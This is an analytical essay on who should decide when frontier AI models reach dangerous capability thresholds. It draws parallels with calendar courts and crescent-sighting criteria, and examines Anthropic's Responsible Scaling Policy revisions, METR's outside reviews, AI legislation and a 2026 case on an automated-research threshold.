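The court at Yavneh tried to keep witnesses and judges apart. No judge could declare a month alone. If three judges had seen the crescent and nobody else had, two of them had to testify before a new panel of the third judge and two colleagues. Maimonides adds that a father and son could not testify as a pair. At an AI company, one employer pays the people who build the model, test it, interpret the results and decide whether it has reached the threshold. A separate safety team helps, but it still depends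 on the same management.

Employees who disagree with a determination are an important check because they can see evidence that outsiders can't. Anthropic's updated policy on reporting breaches, published in March 2026, lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. A METR tally cited by Anterola and colleagues found some accountability mechanism in all twelve company policies it examined, but capability thresholds in only nine.

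### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside reviewers usually depend on the company for access and sometimes for permission to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it sensitive information about the model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report, and said that none of the other reports on its website had required such approval. Readers couldn't tell whether the approval process had changed the report.

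In February 2026, Anthropic promised that outside reviewers would see its risk report with few or no redactions and would publish their assessment. This lets reviewers find gaps in the company's reasoning, but if they see only the report, they can't know what the company left out. METR went further and in October published its own estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. But an outside estimate doesn't change a company's official determination unless the company accepts it.

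Reviewers who want the company to invite them again also have a reason to avoid annoying it. The court at Yavneh also needed its witnesses to come back. According to Maimonides, it gave all of them a large meal and questioned every pair, even after it had the testimony it needed, so that nobody went home discouraged. Their reward didn't depend on what they said. AI reviewers would be in a similar position if they served fixed terms and were paid from a fund that all developers contributed to. They would also need the right to publish their conclusion without approval, even if the company could remove dangerous details from the rest of the report.

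### OpenAI, Microsoft and the expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor since 2019, have already had to agree on who could declare that AI had reached a certain level. Microsoft's licence under their contract didn't extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's board had the power to declare that OpenAI had built AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

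On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a panel because neither could safely leave the decision to the other. OpenAI would save money if it reached AGI, and Microsoft would lose some. Safety thresholds have no built-in opposing party. The developer, its investors and most of its customers would all prefer to hear that a model is below the threshold, and the people a mistake would hurt have no contract with the company.

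The panel would also be a poor model for safety because it could only verify a declaration OpenAI had made. With dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is that the company won't make one.

A panel also needs a definition. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that existing models were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many intellectual tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels of general ability, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim couldn't be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These are one researcher's scores, but they suggest that whoever chooses the experts on a panel can largely determine its verdict.

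In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of how its technology progresses, so they no longer depend on whether anyone finds that AGI has arrived. AI policy could also make less depend on such a finding by requiring light safeguards for every advanced model. But it can't require safeguards as burdensome as halting training for every model, so somebody still needs a reason to impose those.

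### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in giving the decision to someone outside the company. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer disagrees. Since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the resulting duties: it can demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But "systemic risk" is the Act's own category. Companies still define most of the levels that call for stronger safeguards in their own frameworks, and the Act has no procedure for the AI Office to declare that a model has reached one of those levels, such as OpenAI's High.

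American state laws mainly require developers to publish and report. According to Anterola and colleagues, California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer still decides which abilities would create such a risk and whether its model has them. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

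Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, under a law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could find that a company ignored its own test results, but would have trouble showing that the company reached the wrong conclusion if the threshold is defined only as "meaningful uplift".

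Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government much more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Law or proposal | Who can make a determination | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
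| EU AI Act | The Commission, for systemic risk | Test the model; order its restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB-53 | The developer | Read what it publishes; fine it for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Receive incident reports; impose fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | The developer | Audit it every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A federal regulator | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
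| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A federal regulator | Refuse approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A federal regulator | Place evaluators inside companies; limit how fast capabilities grow |

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A court is more independent than a company, but the standard would be hard to meet. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Anthropic's May 2025 policy put it on the company.

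### Should one declaration bind every developer?

If AI policy copied the rule that one sighting binds the whole world, a determination by one company would bind all the others. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, every developer would have had to apply the same safeguards to its latest model. That would have been excessive, because many of those models were weaker and the existence of a stronger model didn't make them dangerous.

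The finding is still evidence about similar models. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and then a rival announces that its own model, which has similar scores on general tests, has crossed it. If the announcement is as strong as one witness's report in the earlier crescent example, the chance rises to 22%. That is well above the 10% at which a company should act if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. One developer's finding could therefore oblige the others to test comparable models within a few weeks, and to take precautions until they have results.

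This would work only if the companies' thresholds were comparable. Anterola and colleagues point out that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. They propose a common minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way of measuring it, and would let any company adopt a stricter threshold. The companies have admitted that they need something like this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations offer similar protection.

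Common numerical thresholds wouldn't settle who decides whether they have been reached. Anterola and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit the results now, and would leave enforcement until a body with the necessary powers exists. The four Southeast Asian governments had common thresholds in 2022 and still split, because they hadn't agreed on what to do with a sighting that contradicted those thresholds. AI developers would likewise need to agree on what to do when a shared test shows that a model is below the threshold but an expert or a real attack suggests otherwise.

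For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate, and checking whether a model breaks the trend. They think this threshold would cover the wording of all three leading companies. But those companies may be progressing at different rates. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, while Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress.

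*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports Google DeepMind's evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

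The two statements might be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. An outsider can see from the scores that Argon was above the trend, but would need the company's records of how it used its computers and staff to judge how much of the improvement came from AI, and so whether both statements hold.

A finding should bind different parties depending on the duty. If AI is speeding up research at only one company, only that company needs to watch its automated researchers more closely. Rivals and governments still need to know, because they may soon face the same problem or have less time to prepare than they had assumed. A duty to inform should therefore cover more parties than a duty to add safeguards.

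### Settling a date and judging a danger

Gamaliel's ruling gave everyone the same Day of Atonement even if the witnesses were wrong, and that was much of its purpose. But if a company wrongly declares that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the model can still help, no matter how many people accept the declaration.

Still, part of Gamaliel's approach carries over to AI. He made Joshua follow the court's date but didn't make him say that the witnesses were right, and he continued to call Joshua his teacher in wisdom. A regulator could settle a company's duties while the argument about the model went on. If it found that a model had reached a threshold, the company would have to apply the safeguards even if it disagreed, and could then bring evidence to overturn the finding.

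A finding that the model is below the threshold should have less force. It could release the company from a duty, but it shouldn't prevent employees or outside researchers from publishing contrary evidence, or another government from being more cautious. Joshua obeyed by not keeping the fast on the day he thought was right, but employees who kept quiet about a dangerous model could expose a great many people to harm.

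A rule can build in this difference by letting either the company or the regulator declare that a model has reached the threshold, and requiring both to agree before anyone treats it as below. Suppose the company would miss 30% of real crossings and the regulator 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 6%. False alarms would become more common, which is worth accepting when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the company raised false alarms for 5% of harmless models and the regulator for 10%, about 14.5% would get safeguards they didn't need.

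The calculation fails if the regulator sees only the tests that the company chose to run, because the regulator will then tend to miss the same abilities as the company. The regulator has to be able to run its own tests on the model. The EU's AI Office has that power, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would probably have it too, but the laws in California and New York leave the testing to the developer.

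## Changing the rule without moving the goalposts

Whoever decides that a model has reached a threshold applies a rule written before the model existed. That rule will eventually prove wrong about something and need to be changed. But the party that most wants a change is often the one the rule constrains, so outsiders need a way to tell whether the change corrects the rule or just lets that party avoid it.

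### A criterion people can revise and a formula they can't

The visibility criterion in Southeast Asia has been loosened and then tightened. Zainal and colleagues begin its history with a 1978 conference in Istanbul, whose limits Muhammadiyah now applies worldwide. The four MABIMS countries chose much lower limits in 1992 and raised them in 2021.

| Criterion | Height of moon | Distance from sun | Alternative |
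| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Istanbul, 1978 | 5° | 8° | None |
| MABIMS, 1992 | 2° | 3° | Moon at least 8 hours old |
| MABIMS, 2021 | 3° | 6.4° | None |

The 1992 limits were too low. The moon moves only about four degrees in eight hours, and the youngest moon that Schaefer accepted as a naked-eye sighting was 15 hours old, so a month could begin with a moon that nobody could have seen. The 6.4-degree minimum from the 2017 review matches the lowest of the usual estimates of how far the moon must be from the sun to show any crescent.

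Zainal and colleagues class the criterion as *ijtihad*, a qualified jurist's reasoned judgement, which can change with the evidence. Only the numbers can be revised, not the instruction to fast on seeing the crescent.

Such a change is fairly easy to check for self-interest, because anyone can calculate which past and future months it would move, and the ministers gain nothing if a month starts later. The first use still caused an argument, because Singapore fasted for a day longer than its neighbours in 2022. A mosque there held an online talk about it that July, and the booklet by Zainal and colleagues followed in 2023. They respond to a claim that Singapore had refused to change the date of Eid merely because it had already set one. They say that Singapore changes a date only for concrete scientific evidence, and that a reported sighting below the criterion doesn't count.

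The Hebrew calendar is known to drift against the seasons, but the usual view is that nobody has the authority to correct it. Only a court of judges ordained in a line going back to Moses could do so, and that line died out in antiquity. Maimonides thought the sages of the land of Israel could restore ordination if they all agreed. Rabbis in Safed tried in 1538, but Levi ibn Habib, the leading rabbi in Jerusalem, rejected the attempt, and the revival faded. If a single community adopted a better calendar, it would keep Passover on a different day from everyone else, as happened in 922, so even people who dislike the drift have a good reason to leave the calendar alone.

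An AI threshold that nobody could amend would go wrong within a few years, whereas the lunar calendar has lasted for centuries. AI developers have been quick to amend their thresholds.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the later changes to it.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
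| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | An overall argument replaces tests named in advance; full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
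| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; company states that it may pause at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the upper chemical and biological threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold reworded; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

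Five of the nine versions took effect within four and a half months in 2026. Revisions then slowed, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

Anthropic changed some rules after failing to meet them. The first version of its policy required tests every three months. After the company finished a round three days late, version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, which the company's tests in one area had not established.

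Anthropic gave sensible reasons. Rushed testers are worse at getting a model's best work, and frequent rounds of testing had taken up time staff could have spent on better tests. But in both cases Anthropic moved the rule closer to what it had already done. Even if each change was right, a company that always loosens a rule after failing to meet it will never have to bring its practice up to the rule.

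Other changes came just before a rule would have applied. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released its first model under ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must cover, eight days before it activated that standard for Claude Opus 4.

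Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) is more likely to lead to this than an employee stealing the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic would also have struggled to meet the stricter reading. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that preventing theft by technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

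### What the 2026 rewrite gave up

Version 2.2 had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said Anthropic could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

If a model could help a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get round its safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back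 until its safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company grades its own progress toward them. It also now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic said it made the change because pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In this "zone of ambiguity" it couldn't persuade other companies and governments to act, and a long laboratory trial that it supported had not settled the question. American politics had also turned against regulation. The highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the think tank RAND had written that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic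 could have kept its promise by defining the upper safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

The ambiguity explains only part of the change, because under the old policy doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards, as happened in May 2025. The promise to stop was so unattractive because of what a developer would lose by stopping alone, and it would have lost just as much if the tests had given a clear answer.

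### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky (2026) is more candid about this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he led the rewrite at Anthropic. He never meant the policies to make one company pause while others carried on, and METR's original proposal had an escape clause for that case. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

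His main argument is about goals. The ASL-3 rules against jailbreaks worked because they were ambitious but achievable. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public target supported by the leadership got them to do it. The next level would have required security against state hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to achieve that without something like a pause of several years. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the threshold was far off.

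Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop on its own if it had found a model over one of the upper thresholds. Karnofsky says this made him feel "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A severe consequence protects people only if someone declares the threshold reached, and it gives the people who decide a reason not to. Having someone else decide would also reduce the pressure, without weakening the consequence.

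Karnofsky addresses the question of what a commitment is worth if its maker can revise it at any time. He answers that this revision was not easy, since he began pushing for it in February 2025 and it took a year. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, though less so than this one, and he wants people to judge each on its merits without presuming that a looser promise is worse. He also preferred to change the policy early, because abandoning it at the last possible moment would have sent rivals a worse signal.

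### A promise its maker can rewrite

A commenter under Karnofsky's post says the rewrite meaningfully broke a promise. The commenter agrees that the text always allowed revision, but objects that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had also dismissed warnings that the company could never secure its models against states and would drop that requirement before having to meet it.

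The critic and Karnofsky agree that Anthropic couldn't have met the upper requirements without stopping, but they disagree about whether outsiders had a right to rely on those requirements. Karnofsky is right if we consider only the policy's text. But many people learned about the policy from staff, and a promise that employees describe as binding has the same effects as a binding one. It can reassure legislators and attract researchers who would otherwise have wanted something firmer.

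The timing also supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of the old automated-research thresholds. Karnofsky fairly argues that an early change is better than a late one, but this change was already fairly late, given that he also wrote that the company's leaders thought models would quite possibly cross the upper thresholds within two years.

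A company will usually keep a promise as long as keeping it is easier than changing it. ASL-3 was manageable, so Anthropic kept to it. A pause of several years would have done the company far more harm than changing the promise, which took a year of internal drafting and drew some angry comments. Karnofsky proposes making promises that are easier to keep, while the critics want to make them harder to change. A drafter can do both by combining modest duties that the company can meet alone with an amendment process that it doesn't control.

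*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a position between the two. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

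The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including the loss of its promise to slow or stop. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with nine decisions that had cost it money and made AI safer. One was to withhold its Mythos models from general release from February until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

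The Mythos delay is good evidence for Amodei's view, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and didn't require the company to wait. On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can hold back without having promised to. But nobody outside could have predicted either decision from the policy, and a company that pauses voluntarily can end the pause whenever it likes. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and Calvin's complaint is about the word "required".

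### Amendment clauses and competitors

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, which can change a rule's effect before anyone amends it. In the case of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic set aside the rule's literal wording in April and replaced it in May.

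All three leading companies have clauses about what their competitors do, but the clauses work in different directions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic made much the same separation a year later. Google DeepMind's framework drew less anger, perhaps because the company had never promised as much.

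Anthropic's clauses can only make the company more cautious. If it has a model past its automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Both clauses are weak because they depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence, and companies know little about each other's unreleased models. If the evidence is poor, neither clause requires a delay. Karnofsky describes the clauses as signals of intent and doesn't claim that they solve the problem of competition.

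European law offers no such exemption, so a developer's duties don't lapse because a rival ignores its own. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the AI Act to keep up with technical progress, but the European Parliament and the member states can block the change. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice may rewrite their own frameworks without the AI Office's prior approval. They have to send the office each version within five business days, with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

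California gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and its justification, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, which Calvin calls weaker because it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The fines presumably apply to that document, so Anthropic can keep amending its better-known policy without legal consequence.

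### What a drafter can require

Outsiders need to see exactly what has changed. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for five of its eight updates, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up comparison of two completely different texts would be unreadable, so a list of every old promise, noting whether the company kept, weakened or dropped it, would be more useful.

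Anthropic already does something like this for its public goals. The archive in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders. It marked the goal as completed on 6 October. Readers can see the original wording, the deadline and the result together, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

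The table compares what the three companies do when they change their frameworks.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated versions | Yes, most with marked changes | Yes, with a change log | Yes, with changes described in posts |
| Published reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval from outside the company | No; the board consults the Trust | No | No |
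| No change while a result is pending | No | No | No |

The last two safeguards matter most, because companies can find a respectable reason to publish for almost any change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside approver. It already has to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, so giving it the same veto over amendments would be a small step. A regulator would be more independent but might take months to approve an urgent correction, so a company should be free to tighten a rule at once and need approval only to loosen it.

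A complete ban on changes while a result is pending wouldn't work, because a large developer always has some model in testing. It would be better to judge each model by the version of the rule in force when its training began, unless a later version is stricter. Claude Opus 4 would then have faced the ASL-3 security standard as it stood before May 2025. If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard, the company would have had to say so or delay the release.

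When it isn't obvious which of two wordings is stricter, a drafter can apply the new one to models the company has already tested, just as anyone can apply a new visibility criterion to old months. If any model goes from above the threshold to below it, the change needs approval as a loosening. The company should also publish its determination for the next model under both wordings, which takes little extra work because the test results are the same. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Publishing both determinations in that report would have shown readers whether the new wording made any difference.

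## A worked case: Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold. The new wording was the third that year. Between February and November the company said that it had not reached the threshold, then that it might soon, and finally that it had. METR reviewed the evidence behind two of those statements and made its own estimate.

### Two branches and three wordings

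Anthropic reaches the threshold if it builds a model that could replace its researchers, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The first condition is about the model's ability, while the second is about an effect in the world that also depends on everything else the company does, such as hiring and buying chips.

From March 2025 these were separate thresholds. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one was dramatic acceleration. The rewritten policy of February 2026 described the acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall progress of AI abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress, which is the more natural reading, and wrote that the clarification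 did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

The July version changed the doubling branch again. The branch has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

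The words "or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold reached before anyone has measured a doubling. But the new baseline makes a doubling harder to reach, because the fastest sustained rate is at least as high as the average. If the fastest stretch was 10% above the average, progress at 1.97 times the average rate is only 1.79 times the baseline.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

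Cotra's calculation shows how much the two readings of the February wording differed. Researchers find better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing power. A model's ability depends on the efficiency of those methods multiplied by the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

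Let *c* be the growth rate from computing power and *s* the growth rate from better methods, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add. To double the total, the methods must improve faster by a factor of

*(2(c + s) − c) / s = 2 + c/s*

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to computing power contributing 50% to 100% as much as better methods. Because METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain, she then uses a range of 2 to 3.

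Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. She guesses that labour needed to be sped up about tenfold by November, though she calls this very uncertain.

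If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, as the other reading requires, running the same model in reverse implies that methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by 21 to 28%. Under that reading, the company would have reached the threshold much earlier. The April clarification may not have changed what Anthropic meant, but it mattered a great deal to anyone who had understood the sentence the other way.

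The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The growth rates given earlier for compute and efficiency would make the factor about 3.4 and the required labour speed-up about twelvefold. If experiments matter more than labour, the required speed-up is larger still.

### February: a survey of sixteen people

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. Models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail.

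The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 staff at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

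That conclusion was slightly wrong, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

METR had more serious objections to the survey's design. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 1%. A company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at 10%, so a survey like this can't settle whether it should act, even if everyone chooses the lowest answer. METR also doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their work, since programmers in its own trial had believed they were faster with AI when they were slower.

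The form may also have pushed people toward low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, along with the small sample and the decision to follow up only with people who had given high answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those people, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

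METR may have given too little weight to the one-sided follow-up. A court that starts the month on testimony also questions only the people who report a sighting, but it is guarding against false reports, whereas missing a dangerous ability is usually worse than reporting one falsely. Anthropic would have learned more by also asking the eleven who chose "Unlikely" how unlikely they meant.

The survey had little bearing on whether progress had doubled. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to work on. In that case the model would not have replaced any researchers, but progress could be far faster. Anthropic did monitor the pace of its models' improvement and shared some of the results with METR privately.

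METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its determination in February. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but its survey was weak support for it.

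### August: just below two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. These included Model 2, which the company kept for its own use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depended on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and left out general skills that count toward the index. If so, an index of general ability can understate improvement in the kind of model that automates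 research.

On the doubling branch, Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

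METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main measures of progress. It thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

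Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and they couldn't have known that the company thought it might be past the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than the error in any measure of AI progress. Singapore's mufti also relied on a small gap when he extended a month because the moon set four minutes before the sun, but astronomers can calculate moonset to well within four minutes.

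METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the risk report covered. At twice the old pace of progress, that is enough time for what used to take more than seven months.

### METR's own estimate

Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not have access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

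Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main published evidence is the company's index.

| Analysis of the index | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
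| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range of estimates under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about as well as its main analysis. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it was.

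METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

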